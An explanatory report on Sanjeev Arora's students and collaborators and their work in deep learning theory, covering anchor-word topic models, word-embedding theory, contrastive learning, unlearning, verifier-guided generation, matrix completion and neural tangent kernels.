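# Sanjeev Arora's students and collaborators, and their influence on deep learning theory

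## Who trained or worked with Arora, and what they had in common

Sanjeev Arora is a computer scientist at Princeton University who became known for his work in complexity theory, the study of how much computation a problem needs, and later moved to the theory of machine learning. He has since supervised or written papers with many of the researchers who try to explain mathematically why neural networks learn. Their work includes research on word vectors, network training and, more recently, a theory of how language models combine skills.

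Arora received a bachelor's degree from MIT in 1990 and a doctorate from Berkeley in 1994, and joined the Princeton faculty that year, according to the National Academy of Sciences, which elected him a member in 2018. His dissertation was on the PCP ("probabilistically checkable proofs") theorem. The theorem states that a mathematical proof can be written so that a checker can catch an error with high probability by reading a small number of randomly chosen symbols, and that this number stays the same however long the proof is. It implies that for many optimization problems, no efficient algorithm can find even an approximately right answer, unless every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve (the "P versus NP" question).

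Arora and several others won the Gödel Prize in 2001 for the PCP theorem. He shared a second one in 2010 for a more encouraging result on the travelling salesman problem, the problem of finding the shortest round trip through a set of points. When the distances between points can be arbitrary, even a rough approximation is intractable. Arora found an efficient algorithm that gets as close to the shortest route as desired when the points lie in a plane and distances are measured in straight lines. His first work in machine learning similarly relied on assuming extra structure to make a hard problem tractable.

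### Provable guarantees and anchor words

Around 2012 Arora began to work on machine learning with Rong Ge, then his doctoral student, and Ankur Moitra, then a postdoctoral researcher at Princeton. Theorists were puzzled that practitioners routinely got useful answers to problems classed as intractable in complexity theory. That label describes the worst case, in which an algorithm must handle every possible input, including inputs designed to defeat it, whereas real text and images are not designed to do so.

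The group therefore looked for a property that real data roughly have and that makes the problem easier, then proved that an efficient algorithm works whenever the property holds. Such a theorem is called a provable guarantee. Most of the skill is in choosing the property, which must be strong enough to make the problem tractable but weak enough that the theorem still applies to real data.

Topic models, which find the themes in a large collection of unlabelled documents, show how this works. A topic model treats each topic as a list of word probabilities, so "goalkeeper" is likely under football and unlikely under finance. Each document mixes a few topics in its own proportions. To produce a word, the model draws a topic from the document's mix and then a word from that topic. The algorithm is given only the documents and must infer the topics from them. Arora, Ge and Moitra (2012) proved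 in *Learning Topic Models* that finding the topics that best fit a given collection is intractable in the worst case, even with only two topics.

They got around this by assuming that every topic has an anchor word, which occurs with reasonable frequency in that topic and never in any other. A document containing an anchor word must be at least partly about that word's topic. Most words need not be anchors, and documents may mix topics freely. David Donoho and Victoria Stodden had proposed the anchor-word condition for images in 2003, calling it "separability".

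The algorithm relies on which words appear together. Pick two words at random from the same document, and let Q(i) be the list of probabilities for the second word when the first word is i. If word i is the anchor of topic k, the first word certainly came from topic k, so Q(i) describes the company that topic k keeps. Any other word could have come from several topics, and its list is a weighted average of the anchors' lists:

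Q(i) = c(i,1) × Q(anchor 1) + c(i,2) × Q(anchor 2) + … + c(i,K) × Q(anchor K)

Here K is the number of topics, and c(i,k) is the probability that an occurrence of word i came from topic k. Geometrically, each list is a point, and the anchors are the corners of a shape that contains all the other points. One easy way to find the corners is to take the point farthest from the origin, then the point farthest from that one, and then repeatedly add the point farthest from the line, plane or higher-dimensional space through the corners found so far.

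After finding the corners, the algorithm solves for the weights c(i,k) and uses Bayes' rule to turn them into topics. Suppose "transfer" makes up 0.1% of all words in a collection, football accounts for 20% of all words, and the weights assign 70% of the occurrences of "transfer" to football. The probability of "transfer" within the football topic is then 0.7 × 0.001 / 0.2, or 0.35%.

A finite collection of documents gives only an estimate of Q, so the theorem also assumes that no topic's pattern of co-occurrence is close to a blend of the other topics' patterns. The number of documents needed then grows polynomially with the number of topics and only logarithmically with the size of the vocabulary.

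Arora, Ge and colleagues (2013), in *A Practical Algorithm for Topic Modeling with Provable Guarantees*, replaced the slow steps of the 2012 method with the corner search and Bayes' rule calculation above. Their version matched the quality of the best existing software and ran orders of magnitude faster. They also generated artificial documents from topics fitted to real text, so that they knew the right answer. The 2012 method made errors on these documents even with unlimited data. The errors largely went away when the researchers gave every topic an artificial anchor word, which suggests that the real topics did not quite satisfy the anchor-word assumption. The newer method was less affected by this problem, although its theoretical guarantee does not hold when the assumption fails.

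### The people and their present posts

Princeton University's page for Arora's group is the best guide to who belonged to it, but it omits Kaifeng Lyu and Abhishek Panigrahi, and its job titles are years out of date. The current job titles in this report come from newer sources.

| Person | Role with Arora | Dates | Present post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rong Ge | Doctoral student, later collaborator | PhD 2013 | Professor of computer science, Duke University |
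| Yingyu Liang | Postdoctoral researcher | 2014–17 | Associate professor, University of Hong Kong |
| Tengyu Ma | Doctoral student | PhD 2017 | Faculty member, Stanford University; chief AI scientist, MongoDB |
| Andrej Risteski | Doctoral student | PhD 2017 | Associate professor, Carnegie Mellon University |
| Zhiyuan Li | Doctoral student | PhD 2022 | Assistant professor, Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago, on leave at Meta Superintelligence Labs |
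| Nikunj Saunshi | Doctoral student | PhD after 2019 | Research scientist, Google (undated listing) |
| Kaifeng Lyu | Doctoral student | PhD 2024 | Assistant professor, Tsinghua University |
| Sadhika Malladi | Doctoral student | PhD after 2019 | Assistant professor, University of California San Diego (announced start: fall 2026) |
| Abhishek Panigrahi | Doctoral student | Thesis defence set for May 2026 | Princeton University at the time of the defence |
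| Anirudh Goyal | Collaborator, never a student of Arora's | Joint papers since 2023 | Meta Superintelligence Labs |

Goyal's connection to Arora is the easiest of these to get wrong, because the two developed the skill theory together. According to an older home page, Goyal was a graduate student at the University of Montreal, advised by Yoshua Bengio. Mila, the Montreal institute where Bengio's group worked, now lists Goyal among its alumni. The best evidence of Goyal's current post is *GitSwarm* (Shah, Samanta and colleagues, October 2026), which lists Goyal at Meta Superintelligence Labs, the AI research arm of Facebook's parent company. Arora is a co-author, with a Princeton affiliation and a note that he did the work at Meta. Li announced a leave at the same laboratory on October 2, 2026.

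Ge was Arora's student and later a collaborator, and the two published together on language models in 2023, a decade after Ge's doctorate. Duke University's *Rong Ge* lists Ge as a full professor, while an older copy of the profile lists associate professor. Ma is the clearest example of a move from Princeton to industry. Ma co-founded Voyage AI, whose models help software find relevant documents, and became chief AI scientist at the database company MongoDB after it bought Voyage in February 2025. AI Engineer's *Tengyu Ma* also describes Ma as a Stanford professor, and Stanford HAI's *Tengyu Ma* gives the rank as assistant professor.

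Liang came to Princeton with a doctorate from Georgia Tech and later taught at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, according to the University of Hong Kong page *Professor Liang, Yingyu*. Lyu spent time at the Simons Institute in Berkeley before the appointment listed on Tsinghua University's page *Kaifeng Lyu*. Malladi went to Microsoft Research in New York after the doctorate and announced the San Diego post while there. Saunshi's post is the least certain in the table because its source, MLtheory@Princeton, is an undated alumni page that also covers other professors' students.

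Many of these people have also worked with one another. Li was a postdoctoral researcher with Ma at Stanford, and the two have continued to publish together. The dblp bibliography *Nikunj Saunshi* lists a 2025 paper by Saunshi and Li and another by Panigrahi, Saunshi and Lyu. Panigrahi's home page lists a paper with Malladi and Risteski, who earned their doctorates years apart. At Princeton, Arora's group shares a weekly seminar with the groups of Elad Hazan and Boris Hanin, according to *Princeton Alg-ML Seminar* (2026). Because of these ties, when one member of the circle builds on another's theorem, it is weaker evidence of wider interest than when a stranger does.

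Some of Arora's students and collaborators have continued to seek provable guarantees in work beyond topic models. Ge held a federal grant from 2019 to 2024 to work towards provable algorithms for neural networks, and Liang published a paper with "provable guarantees" in its title in 2023. Risteski, listed as an associate professor by Columbia University's *Machine Learning and AI Seminar Series* (2025) and SD Tech Scene's *TILOS-HDSI Seminar*, gave a talk in May 2026 that applied the approach to large pretrained models. Theorists have long studied what an algorithm can achieve with access to an "oracle", a black box that answers certain questions. Risteski treats the trained model as an oracle that sometimes answers wrongly. One result concerns systems in which one model proposes steps and another checks them. It shows how an algorithm can use extra computation to improve accuracy by backtracking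 at random, even when the checker is imperfect.

Some of the later students focus more on experiments. According to Princeton University's *Abhishek Panigrahi FPO* (2026), Panigrahi's thesis includes both theory about training and practical methods for distillation, in which a new model (the student) learns from an existing one (the teacher). Panigrahi found that a stronger teacher does not always produce a stronger student, and developed a way to choose the teacher using 1% of the training compute.

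### Basic terms, and two kinds of evidence

A neural network is a function with many adjustable values, called parameters. Training adjusts them to reduce the loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's outputs are. A language model's loss is high when it gives a low probability to the word that actually comes next.

The standard way to lower the loss is gradient descent. The gradient indicates how the loss would change if each parameter moved slightly, and the method takes a small step in the direction that reduces it:

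new parameters = old parameters − learning rate × gradient

The learning rate sets the step size. Computing the gradient on all the data would be slow, so practitioners compute it on a random batch at each step. This method is called stochastic gradient descent (SGD).

The network represents a word, sentence or image as an embedding, which is a list of numbers, or vector. Ideally, items with similar meanings have similar embeddings. Voyage's products depend on this because they find documents by comparing vectors.

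Developers usually train language models in stages. Pretraining uses a large general body of text, and fine-tuning continues training on a smaller set for a particular purpose, such as answering medical questions. A downstream task is one that comes after pretraining and differs from it.

Developers ultimately want a network to generalize, which means performing well on data it wasn't trained on. A network could reach zero loss by memorizing its training examples and still be useless on new ones. Large networks often have enough parameters to do that, yet they tend to generalize anyway, and much of the group's work tries to explain why. Arora's Academy profile says, "We do not understand when or why training succeeds."

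A proof about a simplified model covers every case that meets its assumptions, including cases nobody has tried. It can also identify what makes a method work. In the topic model, for instance, anchor words reduce an intractable search to finding corners. A proof can also show how much data a method needs as the problem grows. But it cannot show that real data meet the assumptions, or that a real network succeeds for the reason given in the proof, since the network might solve the same problem another way.

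An experiment measures the real system, but only under the conditions of the test, and the cause of a result can be hard to isolate. In *GitSwarm*, for example, Shah and colleagues set a team of AI agents to improve a small language model that passes its data repeatedly through the same layers. The agents' best design lowered the loss on data held out from training from 3.265 to 3.187. But it also had more parameters than the original, which might have explained the whole gain. So the researchers tested a version of the design with the same number of parameters as the original. It reached 3.212, so about two thirds of the gain came from the design itself.

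The agents had nearly missed this design. One of them proposed it early, but it was rejected after a test on 128 examples. Other agents tested it again on 512 and confirmed the improvement. A later check of twelve pairs of models found that the 128-example test ranked five pairs in the wrong order, while the larger test got one wrong. Even the larger test could only rank the designs and couldn't show why the winning one learned better.

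## Proofs about simplified models of text

Topic models ignore word order and give each document a single mix of topics. Arora's next model of text let the topic change from word to word. It was meant to explain word embeddings, the vectors that programs such as word2vec and GloVe compute for words based on which words appear near each other. These vectors can be used to solve analogies by arithmetic. For example, subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a vector whose nearest word is "queen". This ability needed an explanation because the programs were not trained on analogies.

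### Word vectors and a drifting topic

Arora, Li and colleagues (2015), in *RAND-WALK*, proposed a model in which a hidden vector c represents the current topic. (The Li here is Yuanzhi Li; the other authors are Liang, Ma and Risteski.) The vector c has length 1 and takes small random steps, so neighbouring words come from nearly the same topic. Each word w has a fixed vector v(w) and appears with probability

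Pr(w given c) = exp(v(w)·c) / Z(c)

The dot denotes the inner product, which is large when two vectors point the same way. Z(c) is the sum of exp(v·c) over the whole vocabulary, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1.

The main theorem concerns pointwise mutual information (PMI), which measures how much more often two words occur together than chance would predict:

PMI(w, w′) = ln [ p(w, w′) / (p(w) × p(w′)) ]

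Suppose two words each have a frequency of 0.001. If they were unrelated, they would occur together with probability 0.000001. If the actual probability is 0.000008, eight times as high, their PMI is ln 8, or about 2.08. The model explains why the inner products of word vectors roughly track PMI, a pattern researchers had already noticed.

The derivation starts by showing that Z(c) is close to a single constant Z for almost every c. This follows from the model's assumption that word vectors point in all directions about equally, a property called isotropy, which gives every topic a similar spread of words near it and far from it.

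The topic barely changes between adjacent words, so both words in a pair come from nearly the same topic c. Their joint probability is the average over all topics of exp(v(w)·c) × exp(v(w′)·c) / Z², and the two exponentials combine into exp((v(w) + v(w′))·c).

Over a long text, c visits all directions equally. The inner product of a fixed vector u with a random direction in d dimensions nearly follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance |u|²/d, where |u| is the length of u. The average of its exponential is exp(|u|²/2d). Taking logarithms gives

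ln p(w, w′) ≈ |v(w) + v(w′)|² / 2d − 2 ln Z

ln p(w) ≈ |v(w)|² / 2d − ln Z

Subtracting the single-word formula for each word from the pair formula cancels Z and the squared lengths. Only the cross term is left:

PMI(w, w′) ≈ v(w)·v(w′) / d

With 300 dimensions, the two words in the example should have an inner product of about 2.08 × 300, or 624.

Arora and colleagues tested the assumptions on word vectors trained on about 3 billion words of English Wikipedia, with a vocabulary of 68,430. For 1,000 random topic directions, Z(c) mostly stayed within 10% of its average. The model also predicts that the squared length of a word's vector rises linearly with the logarithm of the word's frequency, and the correlation between the two was 0.75. The PMI formula fitted less well than the formula for pairs, with an average error of 17% compared with 5%.

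### Why analogies become straight lines

The analogy arithmetic works despite an error of 17%. An error that large should ruin it, because the calculation combines six inner products and the right answer usually scores only slightly higher than the second-best. The group's explanation begins with an observation by the designers of GloVe about the ratio of how often a context word appears near "king" to how often it appears near "queen". This ratio is above 1 for "he", below 1 for "dress" and about 1 for "walks". The ratios for "man" and "woman" are roughly the same.

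By the PMI formula, the logarithm of this ratio for a context word x is about v(x)·(v(king) − v(queen)) / d. Each word in the vocabulary therefore gives one equation for the same unknown vector, v(king) − v(queen). The log ratios for "man" and "woman" are nearly the same, so solving their equations gives nearly the same vector. The two words in each masculine–feminine pair then differ by roughly that vector, which is the straight-line relation that makes the arithmetic work.

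Each equation is noisy, but there are 68,430 of them and only 300 unknowns. If the word vectors are isotropic, most of the noise averages out, and the relative error is multiplied by √(d/n), where d is the number of dimensions and n is the number of words. Here that reduces the error to about a fifteenth of its original size. This would also explain why vectors with fewer dimensions are better at analogies.

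Omer Levy and Yoav Goldberg had questioned in 2014 whether such directions exist. They argued that the arithmetic only finds a word similar to "king" and "woman" and dissimilar to "man". Arora and colleagues replied that an explanation based on similarity alone has the same problem with large errors. For each relation, they also took the differences between paired words and found the main direction these shared. The differences had an average cosine similarity of 0.51 with this direction, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated, so the shared direction is real but individual pairs differ from it considerably. The average for the second most important direction was 0.035.

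The evidence that isotropy is the cause is weaker. Vectors from CBOW, a version of word2vec, were the least isotropic of the four kinds tested, yet they scored highest on analogies, with 74% correct on the larger test set against 71% for the group's own vectors. CBOW's advantage came from grammatical analogies such as "run" and "runs". These depend on word order, which the random-walk model ignores. On analogies of meaning, CBOW scored 79% and the group's vectors 84%. The explanation also assumes the GloVe designers' ratios, so it doesn't derive analogies from the random walk alone. *Understanding Composition of Word Embeddings via Tensor Decomposition* (2019) later added syntax to the model and derived a new way to combine word vectors to represent phrases.

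### Words with several meanings

A word such as "tie" has one vector but several meanings. The same five researchers asked what that vector represents. Arora, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*, proved that in a slightly modified random-walk model it is close to a weighted sum of the vectors that the separate senses would have had. The weights are the shares of each sense in the text. If 60% of the uses of "tie" meant clothing and 40% meant a drawn match, then

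v(tie) ≈ 0.6 × v(tie, clothing) + 0.4 × v(tie, match)

This is because, in this model, a word's vector is a fixed linear transformation of the average vector of the words around it. Averaging over all uses of "tie" mixes the contexts of its senses in proportion to how often each sense occurs.

Recovering the senses is harder, because a vector can be split into a sum in infinitely many ways. The researchers narrowed the choice by making different words share components. Their method, sparse coding, searches for a limited set of directions that can be added a few at a time to approximate every word's vector. They used about 2,000 directions, which they called atoms of discourse, and allowed each word at most five. For "tie", the method found atoms near "trousers" and "blouse", "season" and "teams", "scoreline" and "goalless", and "wires" and "cables". The fifth atom, near "operatic" and "soprano",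 was a mistake, and the last atom or two were often wrong for other words too.

To test the weighted-sum theorem, the researchers made artificial ambiguous words. They picked random pairs of words, replaced both words in each pair with a single invented word throughout Wikipedia, and trained a vector for each invented word. With 10 pairs, the cosine similarity between the trained vector and the predicted sum was about 0.9. With 30,000 pairs, which affected about 90% of the vocabulary, it was still above 0.7.

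For real words, they built sense vectors from dictionary definitions and example sentences, then measured how close each word's vector was to some combination of its sense vectors. The average cosine was between 0.72 and 0.76, whereas a random vector in 300 dimensions would have a cosine of about 0.1 with the closest combination of three sense vectors.

They also set a recognition test with 200 ambiguous words. For each word, the algorithm received 20 candidate senses, each described by eight related words, and had to pick out the word's true senses. When it chose four, 65% of its choices were right and it found 75% of the true senses. Graduate students who were not native English speakers did about as well.

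Similar ideas are now central to interpretability research, which studies what a neural network's internal vectors represent. Under the superposition hypothesis, a network represents more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. Researchers look for these features with sparse autoencoders, small networks trained to rewrite each internal vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. This method resembles the sparse coding of word vectors, but it applies to the vectors a language model produces for words in context, and a trained network computes the weight of each direction.

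### From predicting words to other tasks

As with analogies, it was puzzling that training a language model to predict the next word also makes it good at tasks such as judging whether a film review is favourable. Saunshi, Malladi and Arora (2020), in *A Mathematical Exploration of Why Language Models Help Solve Downstream Tasks*, started from the fact that many such tasks can be recast as sentence completion. For example, if "This movie is" is added to the end of a review, the probabilities of "good" and "boring" as the next word indicate the reviewer's opinion.

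They called a classification task natural if a weighted sum of the true next-word probabilities solves it well. More exactly, some set of weights, none larger than B in size, must achieve a classification loss of at most τ. The theorem then states that a language model's own probabilities achieve

classification loss ≤ τ + √(2B²ε / γ)

Here ε is the gap between the model's loss and the lowest possible loss, and γ measures how well the pretraining text covers the task. If 0.1% of the text is typical film reviews, γ is 0.001, because in the worst case all of the model's errors fall on reviews. The square root comes from Pinsker's inequality, which limits how far apart two sets of probabilities can be when the gap in loss is small.

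The theorem supports the intuition that better language models are more useful, but its numerical guarantee is weak. With B = 1 and γ = 0.001, ε must be below 0.000005 to keep the second term below 0.1. Another version of the theorem replaces the worst-case γ with a measure of how the model's errors are actually distributed.

Experiments with a small version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, supported the sentence-completion idea. On sentiment classification with an added prompt, a classifier that used the model's probabilities for at most 30 relevant words was right 85.4% of the time. One that used the model's full internal vector reached 89.4%, and fine-tuning the whole model reached 92.3%. The theory does not fully explain why the internal vector works better than the probabilities.

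### Two corrections

The 2020 theorem depends only on a language model's loss, however the network is built or trained. A 2019 theorem by Arora, Saunshi and others took the same approach to contrastive learning, a way of training on unlabelled images. The developer makes altered copies of each image, for instance by cropping it or changing its colours. Training then moves copies of the same image closer together in the embedding and copies of different images further apart. The 2019 theorem effectively assumes that all images of one class, such as dogs, produce the same range of altered copies.

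Saunshi, Ash, Arora and colleagues (2022) found in *Understanding Contrastive Learning Requires Incorporating Inductive Biases* that this assumption fails badly. They trained a network to identify which of 5,000 images of the same class an altered copy came from. It was right more than 99.5% of the time, so the copies of different images hardly overlap.

Without overlap, a low contrastive loss guarantees almost nothing about classification. The loss only measures whether copies of one image are close together and different images are far apart. Shuffling the images' positions therefore leaves the loss unchanged, but it can put dogs among cats. The researchers proved that for any embedding, another exists with an equal or lower loss whose classification accuracy is barely better than guessing.

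They illustrated this with artificial data in which a few coordinates determine the label. Two embeddings had the same minimum loss of 4.939, but one allowed perfect classification and the other only chance accuracy (50%). A linear model had a higher loss, 5.134, yet reached 99.5% because it was too simple to represent the bad solutions. An ordinary small neural network had a loss of 5.039 and reached 74.1%. They found a similar result with real images when they added a few marker pixels that identified each image. Two kinds of network used the pixels to lower the contrastive loss and then classified at close to chance. A third, ResNet, did not use the pixels and classified well.

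The theory therefore has to account for the architecture, meaning the way the network is built. The paper proved a guarantee for linear models that does so. *A Theoretical Study of Inductive Biases in Contrastive Learning* (HaoChen and Ma, 2022) went further and showed that a model of limited capacity recovers the groupings in the data that suit its architecture and ignores many others. Experiments in *The Loss Is Not Enough* (2026) found that, without structural constraints on the model, contrastive training fails to recover the underlying structure of data that are not diverse enough, however much data there is.

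The second correction applies directly to language models, and it holds even when the architecture is the same. In *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* (2022), Liu, Xie, Zhiyuan Li and Ma generated artificial text from a random grammar, so they knew the true probabilities and the lowest possible loss. They trained one network normally and another with an extra objective designed to spoil its downstream performance without raising its loss. They also tested the true probabilities, as if a model had learned them perfectly. Both downstream tasks were to identify hidden grammatical symbols.

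| What the classifier used | Pretraining loss | Task A accuracy | Task B accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained normally | 3.204 | 89.9% | 49.2% |
| Network trained to transfer badly | 3.206 | 83.1% | 42.3% |
| True probabilities | 3.196 | 71.2% | 39.7% |

The last row is the strongest evidence against the 2020 explanation. If pretraining helped only because the network learned the right probabilities, nothing should beat the true ones, yet both networks did. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which guarantees good results only on natural tasks, and these tasks evidently aren't natural in its sense. But something else in the network's internal vectors is helping.

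Liu and colleagues also found that downstream accuracy kept rising after the loss had stopped falling, and that larger models did better than smaller ones with almost the same loss. The models that transferred better sat in flatter regions of the loss, where small changes to the parameters raise the loss less. They ran these experiments on simplified text because training a model to the lowest possible loss on real text takes too much computation.

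### Removing documents from a trained model

The group has returned to simple models in some of its recent theorems to study practical problems such as unlearning. Unlearning means removing the influence of particular documents from a trained model, for example after a privacy or copyright complaint. Retraining without the documents works but takes a lot of compute, and it is hard to verify that a method using less compute has removed their influence.

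*Provable unlearning in topic modeling and downstream tasks* (Wei, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) gives an algorithm for removing the influence of deleted documents from a trained anchor-word topic model. The algorithm subtracts the documents from the co-occurrence counts, keeps the existing anchor words and adjusts every other word's weights with a single correction step. It then adds enough random noise to make the result statistically almost indistinguishable from what the same procedure would produce on a model retrained without the documents. The computation needed for the update does not grow with the size of the original collection.

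The theorem also limits how many documents the algorithm can remove before the model deteriorates. With m documents, r topics and a vocabulary of n words, the guaranteed number is m / (r²√(rn)) times a constant that depends on the data and on how strict the guarantee is. For 100 topics and 10,000 words, that is one document in 10 million, multiplied by the constant.

The limit on deletions is looser for a model adapted to a particular task. If the rarest topic the task needs makes up a share q of the text, the guaranteed number of deletions is another constant times mq / (r√(rn)). With q at 20%, this is one document in 500,000, again before multiplying by the constant. The developer must release only the combined model, since anyone with separate access to the original topics could still find traces of the deleted documents. Wei and colleagues note that topic models lack important features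 of modern language models, such as generating text one word at a time.

### Generating text with an imperfect checker

The work on random backtracking that Risteski presented in 2026 deals with word-by-word generation. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025), which Risteski and Moitra co-authored, studies systems in which a language model writes and a second model, the verifier, scores the unfinished text.

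Given a partial answer, an ideal verifier would return the exact probability that the language model will go on to produce an acceptable answer. The system could then choose each next word with probability proportional to the language model's probability for that word times the verifier's score for the text with that word added. The finished texts would follow exactly the language model's own distribution, restricted to acceptable answers.

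Real verifiers make errors, and small errors accumulate. Suppose the language model generates random strings of the letters a, b and c, and a string is acceptable if it contains no c. The letters a and b should then be equally common. If the verifier's score is 10% too high for every string ending in a, the system picks a about 52.4% of the time. A string of 10,000 letters would then contain about 5,238 a's instead of 5,000. Chance variation is only about 50 either way, so almost every string would be atypical of the correct distribution.

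The VGB algorithm can delete the last word as well as add a new one. At each step, it gives each possible next word a weight equal to the language model's probability for that word times the verifier's score for the extended text. It gives deletion a weight equal to the verifier's score for the current text. It then picks one of these moves at random, in proportion to the weights. If the verifier's score for an unfinished text is too high, the algorithm enters that text too often but also backs out of it too often, and in the long run the two errors cancel. The method generalizes a random walk that Alistair Sinclair and Mark Jerrum devised in 1989 for approximate counting.

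The strongest theorem applies when the verifier's scores are always within a constant factor of the truth and the system can check finished answers exactly. VGB then gets as close as desired to the correct distribution, in a number of steps that grows roughly with the cube of the text's length. If the scores are accurate only on average and there is no exact final check, VGB is only guaranteed to give most typical good answers a probability not too far below the correct one.

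In an experiment with the a, b and c strings and a trained verifier, VGB came closer to the correct distribution than the method without backtracking, and its advantage grew as the strings got longer. The researchers also used a small language model, Qwen-2.5-0.5B, to write test cases for a Python function. VGB's error in the distribution of test-case lengths was 69.8, compared with 92.2 without backtracking. These gains mostly required more computation.

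## Proofs about how gradient descent trains networks

Two networks with the same pretraining loss can differ in how well they transfer, so a theory of deep learning also has to explain which network training produces. Ge and Ma worked on the more basic question of whether gradient descent reaches a low loss at all. Gradient descent only moves downhill, so it can get stuck at a local minimum, where the loss is lower than at any nearby point but higher than at the best point elsewhere.

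### Whether descent can succeed

Matrix completion means filling in the missing entries of a table, such as the ratings viewers would give to films they haven't seen. This is only possible if the table has a simple structure. Researchers usually assume that it has low rank, meaning that every row is a combination of the same few rows.

Ge, Lee and Ma (2016), in *Matrix Completion has No Spurious Local Minimum*, studied symmetric tables of the form M = ZZᵀ, where Z has many rows but few columns. The algorithm looks for a matrix X that lowers the loss

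f(X) = ½ × the sum, over the observed entries, of (entry of M − entry of XXᵀ)²

In practice, people started from a random X and usually got the right answer, but most earlier proofs needed a starting point close to the right answer. Ge and colleagues proved that every local minimum recovers M exactly, so gradient descent succeeds from a random start. They assumed that the observed entries are a large enough random sample and that no row of Z is much longer than the rest. If some rows were much longer, a few entries could hold most of the information, and the sample would probably miss them. They also added a penalty on very long rows of X to the loss.

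The idea of the proof is easiest to see when M = zzᵀ for a single vector z of length 1 and every entry is known. At a local minimum x, the gradient is zero, so (M − xxᵀ)x = 0. Taking the inner product with x gives (x·z)² = |x|⁴. The loss also cannot curve downwards in the direction of z, so |x|² + 2(x·z)² ≥ 1. Since (x·z)² is at most |x|², |x|² is at least 1/3, and so x·z is not zero. Taking the inner product of the gradient equation with z gives (x·z)(1 − |x|²) = 0, so x has length 1. Then (x·z)² = 1, so x is either z or −z, and in both cases xxᵀ = M.

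Each step of the proof uses sums over the entries of the matrix. A large enough random sample of the entries gives nearly the same sums, up to scale, so the proof still works approximately when most entries are missing. The more obvious proof, which uses eigenvectors, does not extend to that case.

### Depth and low rank

When too few entries of a matrix are observed, many matrices fit them all, and the training method determines which one is found. A method's implicit bias is its tendency to reach some solutions rather than others that fit equally well. Arora, Hu and colleagues (2019) studied this bias in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Matrix Factorization* by writing the unknown matrix as a product of N matrices, which is a neural network with N layers and no nonlinear steps.

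Extra layers change what this network learns, even though they don't let it represent any new matrices. When the researchers trained networks to complete 100 × 100 matrices of rank 5 from few entries, those with three or four layers made much smaller errors than those with two.

Any matrix is a sum of simple patterns, each with a strength called its singular value. The rank is the number of singular values above zero. Arora and colleagues proved that during training a singular value s grows at the rate

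N × s^(2 − 2/N) × g

where g measures how strongly the gradient favours that pattern. The table compares a small and a large singular value, with g equal to 1 for both.

| Layers (N) | Growth rate at s = 0.01 | Growth rate at s = 1 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.02 | 2 | 100 |
| 3 | 0.0065 | 3 | about 460 |
| 4 | 0.004 | 4 | 1,000 |

All the singular values start near zero and grow slowly at first. The few that most reduce the error then speed up and fit the observed entries while the rest are still tiny, so the resulting matrix is close to low rank. Adding layers strengthens this effect. The proof assumes linear layers, infinitely small steps, and layers that start at similar scales.

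Suriya Gunasekar and others had proposed a simpler description of the bias for two layers. They conjectured that gradient descent picks the matrix with the smallest nuclear norm, the sum of the singular values. That matrix doesn't always have the lowest rank. Suppose a 2 × 2 matrix has 1 in the top left corner, 2 in the top right and bottom left, and an unknown fourth entry. If that entry is 4, the second row is twice the first, so the rank is 1 and the nuclear norm is 5. If it is 1, the rank is 2, but the singular values are 3 and 1, so the nuclear norm is only 4.

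In experiments with few observed matrix entries, Arora and colleagues found that gradient descent favoured low-rank solutions even when they had a higher nuclear norm. The main proof supporting the conjecture that descent minimises the nuclear norm covers a special case, and they showed that it works for any number of layers. If descent always minimised the nuclear norm, depth would make no difference, but in their experiments it did. They suspected that no single norm describes descent's bias and that a theory has to account for the path of training.

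### Very wide networks

The path of training is harder to follow in networks with nonlinear layers, but it becomes simple again when the layers are extremely wide. Let f(x) be the network's output on input x, and let ∇f(x) list how fast that output changes as each parameter changes. The neural tangent kernel, which Arthur Jacot and colleagues introduced in 2018, is

K(x, x′) = ∇f(x)·∇f(x′)

K(x, x′) measures how much a training step on x′ changes the output on x. Suppose the output on x′ is 0.5 too low, the learning rate is 0.01 and K(x, x′) is 20. With a squared-error loss, one step on x′ raises the output on x by about 0.01 × 0.5 × 20, or 0.1.

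In an ordinary network, K changes during training. Yuanzhi Li, Yingyu Liang and other theorists had shown that gradient descent can bring very wide networks to zero training error, and their proofs rely on the parameters changing very little. K then stays almost fixed, and training is equivalent to kernel regression, an older method that predicts using a weighted sum of the new input's similarities to the training examples.

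In *On Exact Computation with an Infinitely Wide Neural Net* (2019), Arora, Du and colleagues proved that a network of large but finite width, trained to the end, is equivalent to kernel regression with the neural tangent kernel. They also found an efficient way to compute this kernel exactly for convolutional networks, which are designed for images. This let them measure how well an infinitely wide convolutional network would perform.

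On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the best kernel classified 77.43% correctly, about 10 percentage points more than any earlier fixed kernel. The corresponding 11-layer network of ordinary width reached 82.92%. Neither used common techniques such as batch normalization or training on altered copies of the images. With three layers, the kernel was more accurate than the network, at 70.47% against 63.81%. Arora and colleagues concluded that finite width has benefits and that kernel theory probably cannot fully explain the success of neural networks.

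The main objection to the theory is that a fixed kernel learns no features. Its measure of similarity comes from the network's design and random starting parameters, so the data cannot change which aspects of an input matter. This can make learning much less efficient. Suppose each input is a list of d numbers, all 1 or −1, and the label is the product of the first two. In 2019, Ma and his coauthors proved that the tangent kernel needs on the order of d² examples to learn this rule.

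Wen, Li and Ma (2023) proved in *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization* that a simple two-layer network with d inputs needs only about d examples to generalize, up to logarithmic factors, if training finds the flattest solution that fits them. In an experiment with d = 30, a slightly different network learned which two inputs mattered: the weights on each had a norm of about 42.5, while no other input's weights had a norm above 5.65.

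### Fine-tuning as a small change

The kernel theory is more plausible for fine-tuning, because a pretrained model may need to change only slightly. In *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2022), Malladi, Wettig and colleagues computed the kernel from a pretrained model's parameters instead of random ones. They tested it on 14 language tasks with the model RoBERTa-base, mainly using 16 or 64 training examples per class.

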